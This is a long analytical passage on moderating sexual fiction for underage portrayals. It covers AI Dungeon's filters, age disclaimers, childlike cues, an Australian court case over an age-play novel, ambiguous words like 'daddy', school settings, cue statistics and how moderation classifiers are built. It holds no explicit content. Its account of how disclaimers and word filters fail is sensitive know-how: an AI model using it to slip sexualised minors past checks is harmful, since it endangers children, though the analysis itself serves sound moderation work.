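Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes the filter as "not always 100% accurate" and says players can mark a flag as a mistake, which sends the story anonymously for review. This seems to conflict with the company's promise in *How does content moderation work?* that humans never review such cases. Marking a flag as a mistake probably counts as feedback, because Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* says that staff read players' inputs only with permission or when a player submits feedback. Latitude has also brought in Hive to score the model's output, and admits in *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* that judging the safety of generated text is a problem "we haven't done well on in the past".

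Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* forbid sexual content involving real or fictional minors in anything that players share publicly. Latitude may block or re-rate a story, or bar a player from publishing, temporarily or permanently. It reserves bans from the platform for particularly serious or frequent violations and for attempts to get around a publishing restriction. Players can ask for a person to check an automatic rating. More accurate detection of ages wouldn't settle whether private attempts to produce such content should carry no penalty.

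### Why a declared adult age is not enough

Stating that a character is an adult helps prevent these false positives when the character's age is unclear and the portrayal fits an adult, as with Robin. But a stated age alone can't settle whether a text sexualizes a minor, for two reasons.

A program has to take an adult's age through the same five steps as a child's. A narrator who says "I'm forty" may spend the next chapter describing a summer when she was nine, so her stated age, though correct, doesn't apply to that chapter. A line at the top of a story saying that everyone in it is an adult doesn't name a person the program could attach the age to.

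The other is that writing the statement costs nothing. How much it proves depends on who tends to include it:

odds of a violation after the statement = odds before × (share of rule-breaking texts with the statement ÷ share of lawful texts with it)

Suppose that one sexual story in a hundred breaks the rule, so the odds are 1 to 99, and that 30% of lawful stories declare an adult age. If only 10% of rule-breaking stories do so, the declaration cuts the odds to a third, or 1 to 297. If 30% of them do, it changes nothing. And if a platform treated the declaration as decisive, people who wanted to break the rule would soon learn to include it. At 60%, the odds would double to 2 to 99, and the declaration would have become weak evidence *against* the story. (All these figures are invented.)

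A stated age under 18, if read correctly, deserves much more weight than a stated adult age, because someone writing a sexual story on a platform that forbids minors in such stories gains nothing by falsely saying a character is fifteen.

Latitude's guidelines for published stories likewise forbid sexual content that implies characters are underage "despite disclaimers". Their example is a story that declares all its characters to be over 18 but takes place in a high school. A moderator applying that rule has to weigh the declared age against the rest of the story, including how the characters speak and behave.

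## Childlike speech and behaviour in characters said to be adults

When a moderator weighs a character's stated adult age against the rest of a story, much of the evidence is how the character talks and behaves. Childlike speech means pronunciation, vocabulary or grammar that readers associate with small children, such as nursery words or always using one's own name instead of "I". Childlike behaviour covers conduct and belongings, such as sulking about bedtime or refusing to go anywhere without a stuffed rabbit. A character with enough of either is a childlike persona, whatever age the text states.

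Childlike speech and behaviour only suggest an age, whereas a sentence like "Robin is nine" states it. Readers infer the age because children usually talk and act this way and adults usually don't, so the inference fails when an adult has another reason to. Someone in their first year of learning English speaks in very short sentences. A stroke can leave an adult struggling to put three words together. An adult with an intellectual disability may collect dolls and need help getting dressed, and may also have a boyfriend. A moderator who treated such traits as proof that a character is a child would in effect bar these adults from love stories.

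### Three uses of the same language

Adults sometimes use baby talk with each other to show affection. For example, a man of fifty is in bed with a cold, and his wife asks whether the poor little bear would like some soup. He answers in a tiny voice that he would. They stop talking this way when the doorbell rings, and no reader pictures the man as a child.

Age play is more deliberate and may last a whole evening, with clothes and toys to match. A text can describe this and still make clear that adults are performing, because the characters talk about it as a game, step out of it to deal with something else, or keep thinking as adults while they play.

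A text can also lead the reader to imagine a child, even if it states an adult age or calls the behaviour role-play. In the sexual scenes of such a text, the character has a child's speech, needs and reactions and little else, and the adult age appears only in another chapter.

The vocabulary can be identical in all three, so a list of words can't separate them. Bea, the 22-year-old who talks and plays like a six-year-old, could belong to any of them. A reviewer would have to read enough of the story to tell whether she is being affectionate, acting a part or simply written as a child and given an adult's age. Some company rules make part of this work unnecessary. For example, OpenAI's ban on "underage" role-play may well cover age play of every kind. But a reviewer who reports a user to the authorities or closes an account for child exploitation needs to know which of the three it was.

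### What research on adults has found

Linguists call the simplified, affectionate style adults use with small children "baby talk". Adults also use it with pets, patients and lovers. For *The Paralanguage of Caregiving* (1981), the psychologist Linnda Caporael recorded nursing home staff and filtered the recordings so that listeners could hear the tone but not the words. The listeners couldn't tell baby talk addressed to elderly residents from baby talk addressed to children. The result doesn't carry over directly to text moderation, because written text lacks tone, but it is still a good reason not to infer a listener's age from a speaker's style.

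Bombar and Littig's *Babytalk as a Communication of Intimate Attachment* (1996) is a questionnaire study of students' baby talk with romantic partners and friends. Students who used it with a romantic partner tended to be more secure and less avoidant in their attachments, which roughly means they were more comfortable with closeness. This fits the common view that couples use baby talk because they feel safe with each other, although a correlation can't show whether the security or the baby talk came first.

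Age play has been studied less. *Adult Baby/Diaper Lovers* (Hawkinson and Zamboni, 2014) probably has the largest relevant sample. It surveyed 1,795 men and 139 women from an online community of adults who role-play as babies, enjoy wearing nappies, or both. Their answers suggested two overlapping groups, one interested mainly in the role-play and the other mainly in sexual arousal. A moderator who assumes age play is always sexual would misjudge many of these people.

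Tiidenberg and Paasonen's *Littles* (2019) is a qualitative study of people who practise sexual age play. It interprets their childlike clothes and manners as play, with its own pleasures and aesthetic, and challenges the common assumption that participants must be sexually interested in children.

Moderators can't take much more than this from the research. The participants volunteered and described themselves, and people whose hobby is confused with child abuse have a reason to present it well. Students aren't typical of all couples. About 93% of Hawkinson and Zamboni's sample were men, whereas the adult who plays a child in erotic fiction is often a woman, as in the Mastrosa case below. The most important limit is that these researchers studied people rather than the texts that moderators judge. Working out how strongly a childlike phrase suggests that a character is a child would require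 knowing how often it occurs in sexual texts that portray a child and how often in sexual texts that don't. A survey of couples can show that the second figure isn't zero, but it can't measure either one.

### The Mastrosa case

In March 2025 Lauren Mastrosa, a marketing executive in Sydney, released an erotic novel under a pen name to 21 advance readers. In it, a character said to be 18 role-plays as a toddler with her father's 45-year-old best friend.

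Many of the angriest reactions came from readers of "dark romance". Moore (2025), in *A Sydney ‘dark romance’ author is charged with producing child sex abuse*, explains that these readers are used to couples with a large age gap but objected to a hero who had first "noticed" the heroine when she was three. Mastrosa, the author, apologized online, stressed that the book was fiction, and wrote that the sexual relationship began only after both characters had reached the age of consent. After a complaint, police searched her home, found 16 printed copies, and charged her with producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material.

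The case came before Blacktown Local Court in December 2025, and Bolza reported the hearing for the Australian Associated Press in *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic*. Mastrosa's barrister, Margaret Cunneen, argued that the book contained no real child, that the character was an adult pretending to be three, and that the law allows people to write about adults who play such parts. Three times she cited a man wearing a nappy and a dummy on a Mardi Gras float as an example of something nobody would call child abuse material.

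The prosecution's case had two strands, which raise different questions. One concerned the man's memories. The police officer who had read the whole novel pointed to an early section, told from the man's point of view, about the heroine as a three-year-old. In the officer's opinion, the book portrayed her at several ages and its sexual content began when she was three. Under questioning, he accepted that sexual touching and intercourse took place only in sections where she was 18. If the case had depended on this strand, the court would have faced a problem about time, similar to the one that arises when a 40-year-old narrator describes the summer when she was nine.

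The other argument concerned the role-play itself. The prosecutor argued that particular chapters imply the character is a child, and that mentions elsewhere of her being 18 don't change this. Read alone, he said, those chapters would be child abuse material.

Magistrate Bree Chisholm read the whole 210-page book and found Mastrosa guilty on all three charges on 10 February 2026. 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026) gives the fullest account of her reasons. She found that the book implied the character was a child, and that its repeated references to her being 18 were not enough to overcome this implication (Turnbull, *Australian author's erotic novel is child sex abuse material, judge finds*, BBC). The character had tantrums, needed someone to bathe her, wore nappies, played with children's toys and used a small child's words. The man used endearments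 suited to a little girl. The magistrate thought it important that the book used this language and these descriptions "again and again" during the sexual activity. In her view, they left the reader with a mental picture of a man and a young child.

She therefore decided, for this one book, that a text can imply that a character is a child even though it expressly says otherwise. The New South Wales definition leaves that question open. A federal prosecutor would also have to rely on implication and could use her reasoning, although a Local Court decision doesn't bind other courts. The state's age limit of 16 made no difference here because the character was pretending to be three.

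On 28 April 2026 the magistrate convicted Mastrosa and imposed an 18-month community corrections order, which is served outside prison under conditions. Mastrosa was also placed on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The maximum penalty for each type of offence was ten years in prison. Bolza reports in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book* that the defence described the book as a mistake by someone who had set out to write erotica, and told the court that the copies had been destroyed. The magistrate accepted that Mastrosa had seemed shocked at her arrest and had co-operated fully with the police. But the magistrate also gave weight to the months Mastrosa had spent writing the material and to deterring others, and said she couldn't justify leaving Mastrosa without a conviction.

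Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* reported that Mastrosa immediately appealed against both the conviction and the sentence, and that Parramatta District Court was due to hear the appeal in June 2026. Such an appeal can reopen the whole question. In an earlier case about drawings, which LEAP summarizes, the District Court reheard the matter on the transcript of the Local Court evidence. The District Court may since have upheld or rejected the magistrate's reading of the novel.

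### The argument for putting portrayal above stated age

The magistrate's reasons, put more generally than she needed to put them, amount to something like this:

1. A fictional character has no age outside the text, so her age depends on what the text conveys.
2. A text conveys age through all its details. The stated age is one of them, and the others can contradict it.
3. When details conflict, readers imagine the character mainly from the ones that are vivid, frequent and present in the scene they are reading.
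4. A rule against sexualizing children in fiction is concerned with what the text invites readers to imagine.
5. A text whose sexual scenes invite readers to imagine a child therefore breaks the rule, even if it states an adult age.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is more questionable than it seems, because a stated age differs somewhat from a character's other details. Novelists can normally make something true in a story by writing it down. If a novelist writes that a dog can talk, then it can, and readers don't object that the dog is otherwise like any other dog. Why can't she make a character 18 in the same way?

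It may be true in the story that the woman is 18 and pretending. Under the fourth premise this doesn't matter, because the test is what the reader is invited to picture rather than what is true in the story. Most of the disagreement about cases like Mastrosa's is over whether to accept that test.

The wording of the New South Wales definition supports counting a character as a child despite a stated adult age. If only the character's actual age mattered, the legislature could have stopped at "is a child" without adding appearance and implication. The case for having such a law is harder to make. The prosecutor argued at sentencing that the novel normalised child abuse material and fuelled the market for exploitation, but the news reports mention no evidence of either effect. In 2002 the United States Supreme Court was not persuaded by similar claims about virtual images. A company, however,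 can refuse to host or generate such writing without showing that it causes crimes.

The third premise is a claim about readers, and it could be false. Some readers may remember that a character is 18 even if she uses baby talk throughout the book. An experiment could test this by giving people passages in which the stated age and the portrayal conflict, then asking how old the character seems. The magistrate had no such experiment. She read the book and decided what a reasonable reader would take from it, as courts do with defamatory articles and misleading advertisements.

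If portrayal can override a character's stated age, it should do so only to count a supposed adult as a child. In Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955), the narrator, Humbert Humbert, abuses a twelve-year-old and keeps describing her as a knowing temptress. If portrayal could override any stated age, a narrator like him could make a child count as an adult by describing her as one. The definition in New South Wales avoids this because it covers a character who is a child, however the narrator describes them, as well as one who is merely implied to be a child.

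### Is the test too vague?

Cunneen complained in court that police have no training in classifying this material and can each apply their own interpretation. The officer in the case agreed that he had no formal training, and when Cunneen asked whether he knew about the kind of fantasy the novel depicts, he said he had done "some light reading". Even an author who has checked that a character is over 18 can't know whether a magistrate will find that the character is implied to be three. Mastrosa told police that she hadn't wanted to publish anything incriminating "unintentionally", and the magistrate called Mastrosa an "unsuspecting" defendant.

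One reply is that a court, not the officer, decided the case after reading the whole book, and courts routinely apply standards like "reasonable persons". The portrayal was also hardly borderline. Experienced readers of the genre objected to the book before any court had seen it, which suggests that Mastrosa could have foreseen the problem. However, people who post in anger aren't a fair sample of reasonable readers.

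The reply works for a toddler persona sustained over several chapters, but much less well for a shy student with a stuffed rabbit. The offensiveness requirement ought to protect milder cases, but it is open to dispute. In the appeal over 21 drawings that LEAP summarizes, the District Court had to consider whether material must be significantly offensive or merely offensive to some part of the community. Moderators have the same difficulty, but a reviewer may have only a few minutes and an extract, while a magistrate can spend days on 210 pages before she decides what they imply.

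### Does literary context change the answer?

*Lolita* is also the usual example for people who fear that courts will punish serious novels. Australia's censors kept it out of the country until 1965. As Moore describes the case for the book, Nabokov lets the reader hear Humbert's obsession from the inside and still see that his account is corrupt. An extract can look like an endorsement of abuse even though the complete novel doesn't, which is why the prosecutor's suggestion about tearing out chapters is a poor test. Almost any description of age play would fail it, since the passages that establish the characters as adults are usually elsewhere.

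Moore doubts that context could justify the sexual scenes in Mastrosa's novel. Readers of dark romance expect the book to be arousing, and the author implicitly promises that it will be, so the genre makes it harder to claim that the scenes serve some other purpose. She also notes, correctly, that the legislation on child abuse material has no defence of literary merit, but a New South Wales court still considers merit when deciding whether the material is offensive.

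All erotica aims to arouse, and nearly all of it is lawful, so an intention to arouse can't show that a character is a child. But it can rule out one innocent explanation for childlike speech. If a survivor's memoir dwells on a child's speech during a scene of abuse, the author may be trying to make the reader understand what happened. That explanation doesn't apply to a romance that does the same thing in a scene meant to be enjoyed.

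### Can one describe adults who pretend?

Age play between consenting adults is legal, and Cunneen's main point was that describing a legal activity should be legal too. The man on the float illustrates her point. He has a nappy and a dummy, which are very strong childlike cues, but he is plainly an adult having fun at a parade.

Everyone can see that he is an adult, but a novelist has to keep describing a character as an adult for readers to see one. On this view, the law allows people to write about adults who pretend to be children, and Mastrosa's book failed because the character no longer came across as an adult in the scenes that mattered.

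This is a good answer if it is true of the book, but news reports of the judgment can't establish that it is. They mention repeated references to the character's age and a plot in which she knowingly plays a part, which suggest that the text keeps the age play recognizable. They also describe sexual scenes full of a toddler's speech and needs, which suggest the opposite. A reader who gives more weight to the signs of age play will think the magistrate punished a description of role-play, but she had read the book and gave more weight to the toddler's speech and needs. Her finding doesn't support the broader conclusion that every sexual story about age play portrays a child. The defence's general claim about writing and the verdict on this novel can both be correct.

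### Why one childlike phrase would not have been enough

Each feature that the court mentioned also occurs in the lives of adults whom nobody would mistake for children.

| Feature in the court's findings | Adults with the same feature |
|---|---|
| A small child's words | Couples being affectionate, nurses, tired parents |
| Pet names that suit a little girl | Many couples |
| Tantrums | Characters in most family comedies |
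| Needing help to bathe | People who are ill, disabled or very old |
| Nappies | People with incontinence |
| Toys | Collectors, and the staff of toy shops |
| Alphabet blocks on the cover | Authors of books for new parents |

The finding depended on the combination of childlike features. They all suggested a toddler's age, recurred through the book, and appeared in the sexual scenes, where little else indicated how old the character was. A single phrase used once can't outweigh a stated age and an otherwise adult character. If one nursery word had been the novel's only childlike feature, the defence's explanation that an adult was being playful would have been much the more likely one. The magistrate didn't rule on such a book, but her emphasis on repetition and placement would not have applied to it.

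A moderator can't simply count cues. Suppose, using invented figures, that one sexual text in a hundred portrays a child, and that each of five cues is four times as common in those texts as in lawful ones. One cue raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. If the cues were independent, all five together would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 91%.

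The five cues aren't independent, because they tend to occur together in age play. An adult who is playing a toddler will probably have the toys, the clothes and the vocabulary, so after the first cue the others are much less surprising in a lawful text. If each of the remaining four is only 1.5 times as common in texts that portray a child, the odds rise by a factor of 4 × 1.5⁴, or about 20, and the probability is only 17%. To do better, a reviewer needs evidence that distinguishes age play from the portrayal of a child, and most of it comes from checking whether the sexual scenes still contain a recognizable adult.

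## Family words, school settings and descriptions of the body

Few stories contain as many childlike details as Mastrosa's novel. In a more ordinary story, Robin, whose age is never given, might call a boyfriend "Daddy", rent a room near a campus and be unable to reach the top shelf. Any of these details might make a moderator think of a child, but they are all much weaker cues than a stated age or a toddler's speech, because many adults use family words for their partners, work or study in schools, or are small. The more common these adult uses are, the weaker the cues. A few surveys cover family words, but hardly anyone seems to have counted the adult uses of school settings or descriptions of small bodies.

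### "Daddy" as a name for a lover

Small children call their fathers "Daddy", so a reader who sees the word in a sexual scene may picture a child saying it. But English speakers have used it more loosely for centuries. Jonathon Green, who compiled Green's Dictionary of Slang, told InsideHook about an example from 1679 in which a highwayman's associates use it to address him. His dictionary lists 17 senses of *daddy*, including the man who gives away the bride and the dominant inmate of a prison wing. Several are romantic or sexual, such as a boyfriend, an older man who pays a younger lover's bills, an older gay man and a masculine lesbian.

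Green thinks the sexual use of "daddy" developed largely in the 20th century. He suggests that it may come from "sugar daddy", which people were shortening to "daddy" by 1922. The dates don't fit this very well, since Prospect's *Word of the month* quotes a 1919 song by Perry Bradford about a "lovin' daddy", and Green's own dictionary cites a popular love song from 1912. Autostraddle credits Black women blues singers, among them Ma Rainey and Bessie Smith, and says that in Black queer communities of the 1920s and 1930s a "daddy" was typically a masculine-presenting woman or a transmasculine person. None of these early uses depends on anyone playing a child.

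Gay men often use "daddy" to describe a type of man. An article in The Conversation summarizes the interviews behind *Daddies of a Different Kind*, a book about relationships between older and younger gay and bisexual men. The author spoke to 39 self-described daddies, aged between 40 and 69, and to 26 men under 40 who enjoyed going out with older partners. Many of them described a daddy as an experienced, settled man who looks after a younger adult and advises him, for instance on his career or on coming out to his family. One 57-year-old said that younger men started calling him "daddy" when he was in his early 40s and that he accepted the role a few years later.

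The interviews can't show how many gay men use the word. But if gay men use it more often than straight couples do, a filter that treats it as a sign of a child will wrongly flag their writing more often.

The only direct figure for couples comes from *That's Not My Name*, a survey by Superdrug Online Doctor, which sells online medical consultations. It covered 1,026 Americans and Europeans who had been in a relationship for at least a month. Of the Americans, 12% (about 63 people) said they enjoyed using "daddy" in the bedroom, while only 3% of the Europeans (about 15) had ever chosen to. The company ran no statistical tests, describes the data as exploratory and doesn't explain how it found its respondents, so the 12% could be far off. Even a third of that rate would mean millions of American adults. The survey also suggests that the word divides people, because 72% of all respondents disliked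 it as an everyday pet name.

YouGov (2025) ran a much larger poll, asking 25,553 American adults which pet name they had used most often for a romantic partner. The summary of the results in iHeart's *The Most Popular Pet Names For Couples* (2025) doesn't include "daddy". This doesn't mean much, since someone who says "daddy" only in bed would probably have picked a name they use more often. Ten percent of respondents chose "baby", as did 15% of the youngest adults. Taken literally, "baby" refers to a child more directly than "daddy" does, but hardly any reader takes it literally in a love song, presumably because everybody has heard it used for adults so often.

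Pet names for children can also become names for lovers. Landmann (2021), in *Terms of endearment in English*, examined 203 such terms from the historical thesaurus of the Oxford English Dictionary and found names for sweethearts, children and elderly relatives in the same category. "Honey child", for example, was at first used mostly to address a child but now mainly means a sweetheart in the American dialects that use it. A moderator who relied on a pet name's origin would keep misreading its present meaning.

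### Forms of address and family relationships

Linguists distinguish between *address*, what people call someone to his face, and *reference*, what they call him when they talk about him. *Forms of address and terms of reference* (Dickey, 1997) uses observation and interviews to study how the two differ, partly to help historians of language judge when they can infer one from the other. Moderators have much the same problem with family words. In "Goodnight, Daddy", the man could be the speaker's father or her husband. In "her father drove her home", the narrator states the relationship, and readers will believe it unless something else in the text contradicts it.

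Grammar gives some help because people usually say whose relative they mean when they refer to a real one, as in "Priya's mother" or "his uncle". But people can also use possessives for lovers. Green's Dictionary of Slang quotes a blues lyric in which a woman sings that it is nobody's business if "my daddy", meaning her boyfriend, has no money.

The same confusion can occur in other languages. In Korean, *oppa* is what a woman calls her older brother, but many women also use it for a boyfriend or husband, even one younger than themselves. *Oppa means more than elder brother* (Weerawutiwong and Fongmala, 2024) cites an earlier study of Korean television dramas that counted 78 uses of the word as a title. Women used it for a lover 38 times, a real brother 25 times and a close male acquaintance 15 times, so a literal reading would have been wrong about two thirds of the time. The proportions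 may differ in ordinary conversation, since television dramas are full of romances. But a platform that translates Korean messages into English before checking them could easily render a woman's word for her husband as "brother".

If a text states that two characters are father and daughter, a sexual scene between them may break a rule against incest. The relationship doesn't establish that the daughter is a child, since a man of sixty may have a daughter of thirty-five. Britain's new offences about pornographic images largely treat family relationship and age separately. A moderator should likewise record a family relationship and an apparent age as two findings, because either can be present without the other.

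### PayPal's rule for erotic e-books

Companies have sometimes handled these subjects by banning a whole theme. On 18 February 2012, PayPal emailed Smashwords, a distributor of self-published e-books, and threatened to limit its account unless it dealt with certain erotic titles within six days. According to Publishers Weekly, PayPal said its banks and the credit card associations prohibited content involving rape, bestiality or incest. Smashwords had to work out for itself which books this covered.

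Smashwords rewrote its terms of service and asked its erotica authors to remove content that broke the new rules. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the policy, which banned "bestiality, rape-for-titillation, incest and underage erotica". Unlike the ban on underage erotica, the incest ban doesn't depend on a character's age, so a novel whose characters were all in their forties could break it. EFF also doubted that anyone could apply such definitions to every form of literature.

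Smashwords had more than 30,000 authors, and many of them were furious with it. It put off enforcing the new terms while it negotiated with PayPal. BookStrand, another e-book seller, had received a similar ultimatum and dropped most of its independent authors. Most of those authors probably hadn't written about rape, incest or bestiality. BookStrand probably found it cheaper to drop the group than to read the books, although Publishers Weekly doesn't give its reasons.

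Writers' and publishers' organizations also objected, accusing PayPal of "functioning as an enforcer of public morality" in a draft letter that Firstpost quoted from a Reuters report. PayPal relented in March and limited the policy to e-books with potentially illegal images, exempting text-only books, according to its statement reproduced in CBLDF's *PayPal Lifts Ban on Erotic Content* (2012). *PayPal reverses course on e-book sales ban* (2012) reports that PayPal also promised to look at individual books instead of "entire 'classes' of books".

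A company that forbids the sexualization of fictional children can't copy the first of these changes without giving up moderation of prose. It could copy the second and judge each book separately. This takes far more work than banning a theme, but it is the only way to find out whether anyone in the book is a child.

### Adults in schools

A school setting doesn't establish that a fictional character is a child. Most people in a real school are pupils, but novelists don't pick their characters at random. A story about two primary-school teachers falling in love could include classrooms, homework and a nativity play without having a child anywhere near the love scenes. Other adults in a school setting could include a cleaner, a parent at a meeting or a former pupil at a twenty-year reunion.

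The words for places of education cause further trouble, because the same word can cover different age groups.

| Word | Adults it may refer to | Children it may refer to |
|---|---|---|
| School | Staff and parents, and in American English university students too | Pupils |
| College | Nearly all American undergraduates | Many British sixth-form students, who are 16 or 17 |
| Freshman or senior | Students in an American university | Pupils in an American high school |
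| Nursery | Staff, expectant parents decorating a room, customers buying plants | Infants |

Americans often call university "school", so an American character who is "still in school" may be a thirty-year-old finishing a doctorate. A reader who knows only the American meaning of "college" might also mistake a 16-year-old British college student for an adult. A moderator therefore needs to know where a story is set before inferring a character's age from the name of an institution.

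The character's role at the school matters most. A character who marks essays or pays a mortgage is almost certainly an adult, while one who needs a parent's signature for a museum trip is almost certainly a minor. The story usually contains this evidence, but a program that searches a short extract for school words will often miss it.

Even a character who is definitely a pupil may be 18, since many people turn 18 in their last year of school. Latitude's rule against sexual high-school stories with an over-18 disclaimer excludes such a pupil too. A platform can reasonably make that choice, because it loses a few lawful stories about 18-year-old pupils but spares its moderators from arguing with every author who adds a disclaimer. Read literally, though, the rule would also exclude the two teachers if they worked in a high school. A rule against sexual stories involving *pupils* would still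 exclude the pupils but allow the teachers.

Pollsters have counted pet names, but nobody seems to have counted how often lawful erotic fiction uses a school or university. Without that count, we can't tell whether a school setting makes a violation twice as likely or twenty times as likely. The answer probably differs a lot between a university and a primary school.

### Small stature and a youthful look

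People who moderate photographs rely on children being smaller and less physically developed than adults. Moderators of prose have only the author's words, and many of those are comparisons. For example, a woman of average height might be called small beside a rugby player. Saying that a man looks young for his age normally implies that he is older than he looks, so it is weak evidence that he is an adult.

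A rule that treated short height as evidence of childhood would consistently misjudge some adults. Men with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, average about 130 centimetres, roughly the height of a nine-year-old boy. A man with this condition who writes an honest love scene about himself has to mention his height or leave out an obvious detail. Other adults have a hormonal or genetic condition that prevented some of the usual changes of puberty. Physically disabled adults may describe a partner lifting them into bed. Many disabled people already put up with strangers who talk to them as if they were children, and a moderator who inferred a young age from such details would make the same mistake.

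The rule would burden trans people in a different way. A 30-year-old trans man who hasn't taken testosterone may have a smooth face and a high voice, and strangers may take him for a teenage boy. Adults who start hormone treatment often call the changes a "second puberty". A 45-year-old trans woman may therefore write about her changing body in the present tense, using words that appear in a program's training data mostly in texts about adolescents.

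An average error rate can hide this. Suppose that one lawful author in a hundred belongs to one of these groups, and that a filter wrongly flags half of their stories but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is then about 1.5%, which looks tolerable, and the company may never notice that a small group of writers can hardly publish at all. (These figures are invented.)

Small stature or a youthful look doesn't establish anything about age without other evidence. A detailed description of a body that hasn't begun puberty is much stronger evidence that a character is a minor, because very few adults have such a body. Under the appearance test in New South Wales, it could count even if the text states an adult age. But a reviewer should still check whether the text gives a medical explanation, and whether the character otherwise lives and thinks as an adult.

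### What one cue proves

That 12% of Americans enjoy a word in the bedroom doesn't tell anyone what share of sexual stories contain it, whether lawful or rule-breaking.

A hypothetical cue might occur in 20% of rule-breaking sexual texts and 5% of lawful ones. It is four times as common in the rule-breaking texts, but its value as evidence also depends on how common those texts are. The table applies the cue to 10,000 sexual texts at two base rates.

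| | 1% break the rule | 16% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking texts | 100 | 1,600 |
| Rule-breaking texts with the cue | 20 | 320 |
| Lawful texts | 9,900 | 8,400 |
| Lawful texts with the cue | 495 | 420 |
| Probability that a text with the cue breaks the rule | 20 of 515, about 4% | 320 of 740, about 43% |

The 1% is invented, but the 16% is calculated from figures in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It reports that in a random sample of text from OpenAI's services, 1.49% was sexual and 0.24% was sexual content involving minors. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 16%, provided that every text in the smaller group is also in the larger one. This should be true because OpenAI defined the smaller group as a subcategory of the larger, but the labellers may not always have applied both labels.

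The 16% is also a rough estimate. The random sample seems to have contained only about 6,000 texts, so the 0.24% would be about 14 of them. With so few, the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 25%, and the 43% in the table could be anywhere from 31% to 57%. The 16% also describes only the users of one company's models at one time. A bookshop that vets its authors would probably have a much lower share.

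At either base rate, a text with the cue is more likely to be lawful than not. At 1%, a moderator who acted on the cue alone would wrongly accuse about 25 authors for each correct accusation. The moderator would also miss 80 of the 100 rule-breaking texts, because they don't contain the cue. The absence of the cue is only weak evidence that a text is lawful, since it lowers the probability of a violation from 1% to about 0.8%.

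The factor of four depends on the kind of fiction being moderated. In a collection of gay romances, "Daddy" might occur in 20% of the lawful stories as well, in which case it would give no information about whether a story broke the rule. A moderator who used figures from general fiction would still treat it as evidence.

### Why three cues may prove no more than one

Robin's story contains three cues. Suppose 1% of texts break the rules and each cue is four times as common in those texts as in others. One cue would then give a 4% probability of a violation, and multiplying the ratios for all three would raise it to 39%.

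The multiplication is correct only if the cues are independent within each group. Among lawful texts, a story with one cue must be no more likely than any other to contain the next, and the same must hold among rule-breaking texts. But these cues tend to occur together, as toys and clothes do in age play. A romance between a university student and an older man naturally includes a campus, the student is often the smaller of the two, and one of them may call the other "Daddy". A reader who notices one of these details shouldn't be surprised by the others.

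An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose all three cues occur only in romances with a large age gap, where each appears in half of the texts, independently of the others. Suppose also that these romances make up 10% of lawful sexual texts and 40% of rule-breaking ones. Each cue then occurs in 5% of lawful texts and 20% of rule-breaking ones, as before.

All three cues occur together in one eighth of the genre (½ × ½ × ½). That is 1.25% of lawful texts and 5% of rule-breaking ones, a ratio of four, which is the same as for a single cue. Among 10,000 sexual texts of which 1% break the rule, about 124 lawful texts and 5 rule-breaking ones contain all three cues. A text with all three therefore has a 5 in 129 chance, or about 4%, of breaking the rule. If the cues were independent, we would expect only one lawful text to contain all three.

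In this example, one cue is enough to show that a story belongs to the genre, and the other two add no information. Real cues usually overlap less completely, so a second or third may add a little. Finding out how much requires counting how often the whole combination occurs in each group of texts that people have already judged. Multiplying the separate figures can't replace this count, even if each figure is accurate.

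A fourth detail typical of age-gap romances would do little to help a reviewer with those 129 stories. A detail that main characters in lawful age-gap romances almost never have, such as a Year 8 timetable, would help much more.

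## How classifiers learn cues, and how over-reliance is corrected

A reviewer who finds a Year 8 timetable in one of those 129 stories can see why it matters, but a program needs its developers to supply the connection. They can list cues by hand, train a classifier on texts that people have already judged, or give a language model a written policy to apply. One line from a love story between two adults shows how these designs make different mistakes. A 35-year-old teacher tells her husband, "Goodnight, Daddy. I still have thirty spelling tests to mark."

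### A list of words

A word list uses only the cues that somebody has added to it. If the list contains family words and school words, the program flags any sexual story that includes the teacher's line. Programmers can narrow the rule, for example by requiring a family word to appear close to a sexual one. The program would then stop flagging the story if the teacher says the line at breakfast, but would probably still flag it if the teacher says it at bedtime, when sexual words are more likely to be nearby.

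A listed word has the same effect in every text, so its false positives are the lawful texts that contain it. Adding words to the list catches more violations but also flags more lawful stories.

The one real advantage of a list is that anyone can trace its mistakes. If the AI Dungeon filter of 2021 was a word list, as one account suggested, a developer could have taken just minutes to find the entry that matched the laptop, though deciding whether to delete that entry would have been harder.

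### A classifier trained on labelled examples

To train a classifier, people collect texts and label each one as breaking the rule or not. The classifier scores a text, and a training program compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

In the simplest kind of classifier, logistic regression, each word or phrase has a weight:

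score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t), where t = starting value + the weights of all the words present

Suppose the starting value is −3 and both "Daddy" and "spelling tests" have a weight of 2. The teacher's line then gives t = 1 and a score of 0.73. If the passage also mentions her mortgage, and "mortgage" has a weight of −2, t falls to −1 and the score to 0.27. (The weights are invented.)

The classifier learns these weights from its training texts; nobody sets them by hand. A word gets a high weight if it is more common in the texts that people labelled as violations than in the others, whatever the reason. The cues therefore depend on which texts people collect and how they label them. If nobody collected any love stories about teachers, "spelling tests" might appear only in violations. The classifier would then flag a lawful love story that mentioned a teacher's spelling tests, and nobody could find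 the reason in its code. False positives from a trained classifier tend to be lawful texts of a kind that was rare in its training data.

Modern classifiers start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so they do more than add up words. They can represent the difference between taking a spelling test and marking one, but they learn to use that difference only if it helps them label the training examples correctly.

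### OpenAI's study of 2022

Markov and colleagues, the source of the 16% base rate cited earlier, describe in unusual detail how OpenAI built such a classifier. OpenAI released the study in 2022 and now offers a different moderation model, so the results are out of date, but the methods are still useful to study. They divided sexual content into four categories.

| Category | Content | Did OpenAI count it as undesired? |
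|---|---|---|
| S0 | Non-erotic or contextualized material, such as medical texts and sex education | No |
| S1 | Erotic content without illegal activity | Yes |
| S2 | Sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, judged mostly by US law | Yes |
| S3 | Sexual content involving minors | Yes |

The classifier was a small language model with eight separate outputs. One scored sexual content in general, another scored S3, and the other six covered hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. An explicit love scene involving the teacher should therefore score high for sexual content and low for S3.

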